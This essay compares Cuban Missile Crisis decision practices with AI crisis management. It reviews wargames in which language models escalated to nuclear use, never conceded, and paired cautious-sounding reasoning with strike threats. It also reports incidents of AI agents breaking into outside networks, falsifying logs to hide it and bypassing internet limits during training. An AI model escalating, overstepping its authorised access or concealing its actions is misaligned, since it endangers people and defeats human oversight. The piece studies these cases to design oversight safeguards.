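Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of the games. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* wrongly reported this as nuclear strikes. Signalling includes alerts and demonstrations in which nobody fires a weapon. The true figures for tactical weapons are still high.

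GPT-5.2 seemed to become much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. In games without one, it lost all four of its matches against other models and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games. In games with one, it won six of eight matches and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story, because the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios. If time pressure was the cause, a leader who told such an adviser that only hours remained might get more aggressive advice for that reason alone. This could have happened in 1962 even though Kennedy refused to set Khrushchev a seventy-two-hour deadline, because his staff might well have included one in a prompt.

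The models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, even when they were losing. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of all choices. An adviser with this habit would not have suggested removing the Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

The game may have encouraged the habit, since every match ended with a winner and a loser. In 1962 both leaders could present the settlement as a success, but a game that scores only one side as the winner offers a model little reward for finding such a settlement.

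The accident rule also affected the results. Three of the models' choices ended in all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini's was deliberate. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the program raised it to the maximum. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents in the game could only make matters worse, and happened only after a model had reached the level of nuclear signalling. In 1962 chance sometimes helped, as it may have when a signals officer got stuck on B-59's ladder.

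The three models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times what the ExComm's members said in forty-three hours of recorded meetings. Much of it sounds prudent. In one game Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation," and in the same turn threatened a strategic nuclear strike. Gibson worried that the ExComm's members had stopped mentioning the dangers, but Claude stated the danger and made the threat anyway. A leader therefore could not take a careful-sounding explanation as a sign of careful advice.

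### How wording and chance change the advice

A few words of instruction can make a model much less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) rebuilt the 2024 wargame with one small model, Mistral-7B, playing all eight nations. On each of 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions. Scores ranged from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

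They tried two kinds of change, running the game ten times for each setting. They lowered the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, and they added about fifty words to the instructions. The added text either summarised research on escalation or told the model to write down privately, before acting, how it would balance its aims against the risks or how it might de-escalate.

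| Setting | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | Less than a point lower | 8% |
| Write down how to balance aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Write down how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The nations still escalated somewhat in every version, but violent actions fell by more than 80 per cent with the de-escalation instruction. With that instruction, no nation took nuclear action in any of the ten runs. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

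Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that a user who wants this model to be more restrained can make it so. They did not test instructions that push the other way, but fifty words might make the model more aggressive just as easily. General LeMay's staff would have written different instructions from Adlai Stevenson's. Lowering a model's temperature also makes its suggestions less varied, which is a drawback for a leader who has too few options and may want unusual ones. As Elbaum and Panter admit, the game also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so its scoring would have rated ignoring the missiles in Cuba above the quarantine.

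Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, ran a much larger test. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and added sentences to the text to make 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear force in between 8 and 23 per cent of their answers, and nearly all of those recommended only the threat.

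The models' answers often changed when the researchers repeated a prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67 per cent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three chose them more often when the prompt said that the country's survival was in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Jensen and colleagues point out that different advice for different countries may be sensible, and their test has no correct answers to compare it with, but it is harder to defend different advice in reply to the same question.

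An official who asks an AI model a question only once cannot know that the next answer might have been the opposite. Asking five times would expose the disagreement. But it would not be like consulting five advisers, because all the answers come from the same training and could share a mistake, as Kennedy's two drafting groups did about Berlin.

### What a simulated crisis can show

GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and the benchmark. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's games with deadlines, whereas in the benchmark no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 1.9 per cent of its answers. A gap this large must come mostly from how the tests were designed. In Payne's games, models played one opponent over many turns and could lose, while each benchmark test was a single question with no follow-up. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an AI adviser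 would recommend a nuclear attack to a real president.

Researchers have also had language models replay the crisis of October 1962, but the reassuring results prove little. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), a model played out the crisis 60 times in games of up to four moves, and 93 per cent of the paths ended in de-escalation. But the model had almost certainly learned from its training data how the crisis ended. In *From Script to Stage*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had AI agents act for the United States and the Soviet Union through the thirteen days. When the agents departed from the storyline, a supervising program inserted a "correction event" to bring them back, so any match with history was partly a result of the design.

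Unlike these replays, a real crisis would be unfamiliar. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. There have been few nuclear crises to learn from.

Neither models nor human players have anything at stake in a game, whereas a real leader feels fear, and Khrushchev's retreat depended on it. Most of these experiments also leave out the person who would receive the advice. Payne's models played the leaders themselves, whereas Kennedy could listen to the Joint Chiefs and refuse them. The simulations are useful for identifying faults to look for, such as a model never proposing a concession, but they can't show whether a tired president would notice them.

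### Slovic and Lin's argument

Accurate advice could also lead to disaster, according to *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, who works on technology and security, argue that AI can contribute to a nuclear war without launching a weapon or recommending a strike. It can do so because it shapes what leaders see, and people are already bad at judging mass death.

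Their main concern is "psychic numbing", which means that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. In a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults, researchers described a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troops killed. Of the respondents who read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the war. Of those who read that it would kill two million, 27.6 per cent still preferred it.

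The researchers then showed everyone both strikes together. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent. Slovic and Lin think that the larger strike made the smaller one look acceptable. Any such effect appears modest, since about 35 per cent chose the smaller strike, compared with 31.6 per cent when it was the only nuclear option.

A survey of the public about an imaginary war is also weak evidence of what a president would do. Still, a similar effect may have occurred on the first morning of the missile crisis, when Kennedy favoured the smallest of three possible attacks. Bombing only the missile sites could look moderate next to a general air campaign and an invasion. An AI system that produced twenty military options in a minute could have the same effect even if everything it wrote were true.

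Slovic and Lin add that warnings, images and interpretations now arrive faster than people can absorb them. In their hypothetical exercise, AI correctly detects that missile launchers are moving, and a worried official starts to suspect hostile preparations. Better detection would not help, because the official would still have to guess why they were moving. Kennedy's analysts were also right about the missiles in Cuba, but his advisers misjudged why Khrushchev had sent them.

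The argument is persuasive about the limits of accuracy but less so about AI making matters worse. Psychic numbing also affects leaders who read paper memoranda, and an AI system could present the survivors' hunger and ruined hospitals as vividly as the military gains. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also places the danger in human decisions. If that is right, much depends on what leaders ask the systems to show them.

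### Where AI could improve on the ExComm

Supporters of AI advice say language models can take in more information than people, work through it faster and run many more simulations. Elbaum and Panter add that models can produce ideas without human bias or emotion. But in the benchmark, the models' advice varied with the name of the country, which casts doubt on the claim about bias. The claim about information is stronger, and a good search might have caught several of the mistakes made in 1962.

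An AI adviser with access to the files could have found the CIA's overlooked report on Soviet missiles in East Germany in seconds. It could also have shown McCone's photograph of the Luna rocket alongside the invasion plan, which might have prompted someone to ask about nuclear warheads. A search would have helped less on the Soviet side, where officers had spotted the problem with the palm trees but their superiors would not reconsider the plan.

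AI could also have lengthened the list of options. Nobody at the first ExComm meeting suggested a blockade instead of bombing, and almost any current chatbot would include one if asked for alternatives. But the advisers learned how much they disagreed about the blockade's purpose only by writing the plan themselves. If an AI system had delivered two finished plans by lunchtime, the advisers might have picked one without discovering that disagreement.

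The ExComm also lacked someone who could explain how Cuba looked from Moscow or Havana. Payne's models were often good at this kind of task and usually predicted their opponents' moves fairly well, but they failed when it mattered most. In two games with deadlines, Gemini predicted from GPT-5.2's record of unfulfilled threats that it would hold back again, just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. An AI system might still have raised the defence of Cuba as a possible Soviet motive on the first day, which would have been useful even if its forecasts were unreliable.

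Faster analysis gives a leader more time to deliberate only if the leader does not act sooner as a result. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, as saying that AI tools let commanders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" and do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He insisted that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. Acting before the enemy can react may be the right aim in a battle, but Kennedy benefited from giving Khrushchev time to turn his ships around.

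The time that AI saves could go into checking evidence. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military missed a note saying that one target was a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's work on AI, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. A second system could have searched the files for such notes. It could also have checked the claim about the Chinese ship against the manifest before any aircraft took off, if it had read the original intelligence as well as the analyst's finished report.

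## Which practices of 1962 could help leaders facing fast AI developments

Leaders could copy seven practices from October 1962 when AI develops fast: checking reports against the original evidence, delaying irreversible action, starting with a reversible step, having rival groups write and criticise the options, keeping a direct line to the opponent, leaving someone at the scene able to refuse, and offering the opponent a way out. Each depended on conditions that may not hold for a decision about AI. Companies and governments tried several of these practices between July and November 2026, which provides some early evidence of how well they work.

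### Delaying irreversible action

Kennedy could wait six days because the missile sites became ready one at a time, an air strike remained possible, and the Soviets did not know he had found the missiles. A company that pauses training can also still choose what to do later. But nobody can give it an estimate of how much the danger will have grown by a given date, and its competitors keep working.

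In July 2026 nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, according to a Reuters count cited by Voice of America. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then spent two weeks without running the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability.

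On 20 September, twenty-three days after OpenAI lifted the hold on its largest run, one of its agents in training got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference means running an existing model.) The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to this incident. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

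The September incident does not prove that the August pause failed. Two weeks may have been too short to fix the problem, or OpenAI may have used the time to improve its monitoring and then caught something it would previously have missed. Kennedy's week was useful because his analysts found more missile sites and his advisers wrote plans. A company cannot tell whether a pause has lasted long enough unless it decides at the start what it wants to find out.

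Most opponents of a pause say that rivals will gain from it. Anthropic accepted part of this argument in February, when it dropped a promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Matthew Kroenig applies the argument to governments and thinks Washington should push ahead until it can trust Beijing, according to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *WORLD ROUNDUP Trump’s Axis of Ignorance*.

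Rivals gain more the longer the pause lasts. If the American lead over China is two to three months, as The Cipher Brief's article estimates, stopping all work for two weeks would use up a sixth to a quarter of it. OpenAI stopped only part of its training in August, so it presumably lost less. But one American company's lead over another may be much smaller, and two weeks could be enough to lose it.

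The American government has also slowed Chinese developers by other means. In November it began to require licences for foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies large amounts of computing power on advanced American chips. Fraza, a Ukrainian news site citing Reuters, reports that this may delay the Chinese company Z.AI's next flagship model from the end of 2026 to 2027. Its competitor Moonshot AI expects the time between its large models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing. If these forecasts are right, American companies could pause for several weeks without falling behind either company. But Beijing called the restrictions "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, so they also make an agreement harder.

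In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic head Dario Amodei tries to answer the objection. He proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported. The steps that might make a company lose its lead depend on others taking part.

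The essay therefore has a gap, because the only step companies have promised does not slow anything down. Evaluators inside each company could still help if they could confirm that a rival had paused, since some leaders would stop given good evidence of this. The other two steps face a president who opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

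On this evidence, the drawbacks of a short pause with a definite purpose seem tolerable. The objection is much stronger against an open-ended pause by a single company, like the one OpenAI began in September.

### Starting with a reversible step

Under the quarantine, the navy could stop a Soviet ship and let it go an hour later. The quarantine also came with a demand, so Khrushchev knew what would end it, and Kennedy held an air strike in reserve in case it failed.

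Companies can take similar steps. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI can still release the model later, but it could not have recalled the copies if it had published the model for anyone to download. Companies can therefore use this practice much more freely before a release than after it.

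Taylor objected that a blockade would leave the missiles in Cuba. The same objection applies to a company that stops training its next model but keeps running its current ones. OpenAI's September pause partly addressed this by also restricting existing models, and in that respect it went further than the quarantine.

The new American licensing rules also look reversible, because the government can grant licences whenever it likes, but they include no AI safety demand that Beijing could meet to end them. They may also have lasting effects. In an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was ordering few H200s, the most advanced chips it is allowed to buy from the American company Nvidia, while it tried to build its own. If China succeeds in replacing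 American chips, lifting the restrictions will not restore the influence Washington has now.

A step may also be reversible for the leader who orders it but much less so for the people it affects. Kennedy could end the quarantine with one order, but that would not have helped if Savitsky had already fired his torpedo. Before a company suddenly stops its AI agents in the middle of a task, it should find out what they are connected to.

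### Having rival groups write and criticise the options

On 19 October Kennedy's advisers had most of a day to draft two plans, exchange them and answer each other's criticisms. They disagreed openly, and Kennedy had not yet told them what he had chosen. A company deciding whether to continue a training run usually has that much time, and OpenAI had weeks in August. Nobody has a day while AI agents are breaking into another organisation's computers, so people would have to write those plans in advance.

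The best reason to doubt this practice is that people in the same organization may share blind spots. Both of Kennedy's groups assumed Khrushchev was thinking mainly of Berlin. At an AI company, both groups might assume the model is basically sound and disagree only about how long to wait.

One remedy is to have outsiders write one of the papers. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do this if they are allowed to see the evidence and report directly to the decision-makers. In a partial precedent, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood, published their own reports on the Hugging Face attack the same day as OpenAI, 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The reports came six weeks after the attack but two days before OpenAI lifted the hold on its largest training run. It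 is unclear whether they influenced that decision.

A president's advisers may all agree on how the Chinese government sees an American measure and all be wrong. An outsider who knows the other government well should therefore write one of the rival papers and predict in it how that government would interpret each option.

### Checking the underlying evidence

Soviet crews could camouflage the missiles in Cuba, but they could not alter the photographs that U-2s took. The evidence of what an AI agent did consists mostly of computer records that the agent may have been able to access. Such records are closer to reports written by the missile crews than to aerial photographs. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

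AI companies could meet the 1962 condition by keeping a second record that no agent can change. They could also compare their records with those of the organisation that the agents entered, because the two sets are less likely to contain the same falsehood.

The Australian break-in shows why this comparison matters. OpenAI says that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June, one of its models entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). On Chinese state television, CCTV News's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* ("A turning point for AI in China and the US?", 2026) names a different body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and says that the agent obtained internal files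 and tried to write to the server.

OpenAI's account is the more direct source. But finding no evidence of access is reassuring only if the records would have shown any access, and the Australian government is better placed than OpenAI to check whether they would have.

Checking takes time, and records of a break-in can reveal weaknesses that neither side wants to disclose. Analysts in 1962 were also short of time, so they sent out what they knew and corrected it in almost daily supplements. On disclosure, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, suggests that China and the United States might begin by sharing limited technical information that gives away nothing sensitive. Even a brief check can be enough, as when Americans called off boarding a Chinese ship after rechecking the intelligence at the last minute.

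### Keeping a direct line to the opponent

Kennedy and Khrushchev could settle their dispute through slow telegrams because each could give orders to the forces that worried the other. The two governments set up the 1963 hotline to speed up their messages. In an AI crisis, a leader may be able to send a message within minutes but have no reliable information to put in it, because a company holds the facts.

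The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to build a line of this kind. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical texts that the two governments published after Trump and Xi met in Washington. They agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents and set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

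Accounts conflict on whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told Chinese state television that he understood it was already operating. The Huxiu commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss about AI?") described it in late September as still a concept. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent leads the talks for the American side, so the channel was probably not yet operating when Rudd spoke.

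#### What would trigger a message

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. The experts VOA interviewed proposed different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at the Australian portal would meet Triolo's threshold, but by OpenAI's account it did not cause the kind of harm Chan described.

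A low threshold could send too many warnings through the channel. Huxiu cites a count by CLTR, a British research organisation, of 306 incidents worldwide in July in which AI systems got out of control, or about ten a day. Most would not concern both countries, but officials who often receive warnings about minor events may stop reading them closely.

The governments may also disagree about who applies the threshold. According to Huxiu, it is unsettled who would judge whether something is a serious threat to national security, and China insists on reciprocity so that the United States cannot set the definition alone. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but a country whose network has just failed may not be able to tell which has happened. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites Christopher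 LaRoche's point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

#### What the November talks produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC they had agreed that it was good to have some limits on AI, at least minimal ones. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to HK01's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI* (2026). In the Chinese account, from Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. Vladimir Putin, who joined them for part of the day, said all three leaders broadly agreed that they should pay attention to the security threats, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald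 Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

The most specific result was an understanding about military AI, which Bessent described the next day but which does not appear in any written statement from the talks. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, under Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. No result of that round seems to have become public by early December. More than nine weeks after the September agreement, there was still no published rule for what would trigger use of the channel.

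This is slow, but the hotline also took eight months after the Cuban crisis to reach a signed agreement. The hotline did not need a definition of an emergency because the leaders themselves would decide when to use it. The AI channel is also for technical staff, who would need a rule for when to use it.

#### Whether the line would stay open

China has suspended a hotline with the United States before, in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed to restore it in November 2023 but made little use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Regular talks on safety at sea also stopped that August and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. A channel that closes whenever relations worsen is least available when the danger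 is greatest. By 1 December, relations had begun to worsen again over chips and American warnings to businesses.

A more technical channel might last longer. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) examines the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. The American and Russian centres still run a round-the-clock link for short messages about arms-control treaties, even though the two governments are on very bad terms. Working staff who send routine notices every week are less of a target for politicians than a telephone line between defence ministers. The militaries of the United States and China restarted talks on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November.

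Al-Sayed points to a deeper weakness in using these centres as a model. They pass on what a government knows about its own actions, but the American government depends largely on what companies choose to report about AI. Triolo likewise thinks both countries first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, the direct line would connect two governments that might not know what had happened.

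### Leaving someone on the spot able to refuse

Arkhipov could help calm his captain because he was there, saw the Americans' signals, and had enough rank for the captain to listen. But an AI agent may finish breaking into a computer system before any person sees it. People can still refuse to go ahead at certain moments, such as when a company starts a training run, when it connects agents to the internet, and when an alarm goes off, so an engineer on the night shift must be allowed to stop the agents without first waking an executive.

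The understanding that Bessent described in November concerns this practice. In a single interview, he said both that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is narrower and might not cover boarding a single ship. Neither version requires the human to have the time and authority to refuse. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

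Letting people on the spot decide can also start a disaster. The Soviet generals who shot down Major Anderson's plane acted on their own because they could not reach their commander. Leaders can guard against this by letting people on the spot stop an action but not start or escalate one. This rule suits AI companies well because a training run stopped by mistake can be restarted. It works only if the company does not punish engineers for false alarms, since an engineer who is punished for one may not stop a run the next time.

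#### Warning from below

Someone who refuses to go along or spots a problem must also be able to tell the top leaders. General Statsenko's officers knew in July 1962 that palm trees would not hide the missiles, but Khrushchev apparently never heard this.

In the Australian case, OpenAI took until August to notice the June break-in and until September to tell the Australian government. Apparently nobody knew about the break-in before August, so nobody could have refused or warned anyone, and the remedy for that delay is better monitoring. OpenAI may have needed some of the time after August to establish what had happened, but a government that learns of a break-in weeks late cannot protect its systems in the meantime. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September, according to CCTV News.

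The Hugging Face attack ended on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and by the 20th OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible. The public disclosure may explain much of why discovery took one week here and two months in the other case, though two cases are not enough to be sure. If so, companies are poor at noticing what their own agents have done until somebody complains. US law does little to make up for this. Al-Sayed writes that some of the recent break-ins came to light only because companies reported them voluntarily.

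Companies object that early reports are often wrong and cause needless alarm. The solution is to label them as provisional. In October 1962, analysts rightly told Kennedy about the missiles before they could tell whether any were ready to fire.

### Offering the opponent a way out

Khrushchev accepted a settlement that he could describe as saving Cuba. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade and gave up some obsolete missiles in Turkey. Max Kennedy, a son of Robert Kennedy, told CCTV News that the last lesson in his father's memoir was to put oneself in the other country's place.

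Washington has little to offer Beijing on AI that China would value and the United States could easily give up. China wants advanced chips, but according to Huxiu, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer kept export controls off the agenda in September. Chips also differ from the Jupiter missiles because supplying them would strengthen China in the competition that the two governments are trying to make safer.

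Governments can make smaller concessions, as they did in the September texts. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "SI", but Beijing kept writing "AI", so each government could present the agreement at home in its own words. After an accident, the country responsible could offer help with repairs, share its records, or let the other side make the first announcement.

Critics say such offers reward bad behaviour. Kennedy avoided part of that criticism by making his promise about the Jupiters in secret. Secrecy would be harder to justify with AI, because other countries using the same company's systems might be in danger too. An offer to repair damage and explain what happened would not need to be secret.

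Companies also need a way out. A developer that expects the same punishment whether it reports an accident after a day or after two months has a reason to wait and hope that nobody notices. Governments could impose a lighter penalty on companies that report promptly. Al-Sayed warns that handling AI incidents as a matter between states can hide failures the developer is responsible for, and leniency carries the same risk. Governments could address this by reducing only the penalty for breaking the reporting rules and keeping the company liable for the harm.

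No offer of this kind can fix an AI system that its developers do not know how to align.

### A worked example

Liao complains that there are too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a conflict. Suppose an American company is training a new model, and at 2 a.m. in California (6 p.m. in Beijing) some of its agents enter a Chinese government network that schedules deliveries to hospitals. Nobody told the agents to do this. Some deliveries stop, and neither government knows why.

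| Hours after entry | Practice | What it would require | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Someone on the spot able to refuse | The engineer on duty sees an alarm and stops every agent without asking permission | There is no alarm, or it is one of thirty that night |
| 1–2 | Reversible step | The company cuts the model's internet access and preserves all records | Agents stopped halfway leave the hospital network in a worse state |
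| 2–5 | Checking the evidence | Staff and an outside evaluator compare records that the agents could not change, and look for any human instruction | The agents falsified the main log, and the best remaining record is in Beijing |
| 5–8 | Rival groups | The company tells Washington. One group of officials argues for warning Beijing now, another for waiting until the facts are firmer | The company's lawyers delay the call, or both groups assume that Beijing has noticed nothing |
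| 8 | Direct line | Washington reports the entry, says the agents have stopped, lists what it does not know, and promises another message at a set time | It is 2 a.m. in Beijing and nobody with authority is on duty, or officials think the message is a cover for an attack |
| 8–24 | Delaying irreversible action | Beijing holds back any retaliation, and Washington avoids military moves that could look like a second stage | Patients die, or a Chinese unit strikes back without waiting for orders |
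| 24–72 | A way out | Washington offers repairs and a joint comparison of records, and lets Beijing announce the incident first | The story leaks, or Beijing demands chips as compensation |

Several of these practices conflict. The evidence check and the rival papers together take six hours, and Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to California in that time. A warning sent after that would look much more like an excuse. It would be better for the company to call Washington at hour two and for Washington to send a provisional notice immediately, then the evidence later.

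Agreeing in advance on what triggers a notice would save most of the remaining time. If the governments had already decided that any unauthorised entry into a government network required one, officials would not have to argue about whether to send it and could spend the hours on the harder question of what to offer. Because the definitions are missing, each government has to hold its own debate in the middle of the incident.

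Beijing might notice the break-in first and ask Washington about it at hour three. If the company has not reported it, American officials can truthfully answer that they know nothing, but they would say the same if they were lying. Kennedy's advisers learned from Gromyko's assurances in October 1962 how little such statements can be trusted. In the Australian case, the company did not know of its break-in for about two months, or some 1,400 hours. With a delay that long, Beijing would decide what the break-in meant before any of the steps in the later rows of the table took place.

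How quickly leaders need to be told also depends on which network is involved. Al-Sayed notes that military and nuclear command systems may be entangled with other systems, and that American policy in 2022 suggested the United States might answer some very serious non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons. Sisson thinks news of an incident involving nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. In that case, eight hours would be far too long, and the first notice would have to go out before anyone had checked much.

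### How well each practice transfers

The ratings below assume that the people deciding have at least a few days, except where the table says otherwise.

| Practice | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying irreversible action | Transferable with changes | A short pause costs little if the company knows what it wants to learn. A long one needs rivals to pause too, and someone to confirm that they have |
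| Starting with a reversible step | Transferable | Companies can stop runs, restrict access and postpone releases. They have to do so before anyone can copy the model |
| Rival groups | Transferable | It needs about a day and people who disagree. Outsiders should write one of the papers, and plans for fast incidents must exist beforehand |
| Checking the evidence | Transferable with changes | Agents may be able to alter the records, so companies need a protected copy and a comparison with the victim's records |
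| A direct line | Transferable with changes | The US–China channel needs a trigger, staff on duty at all hours, and rules that make companies report to their own governments |
| Someone on the spot able to refuse | Transferable with changes | People can refuse before a run starts or when an alarm sounds, but agents can act faster than anyone can object |
| A way out for the opponent | Between governments, transferable with changes; for an unaligned AI system, not transferable | Governments and companies want things that others can offer. A technical failure does not respond to an offer |
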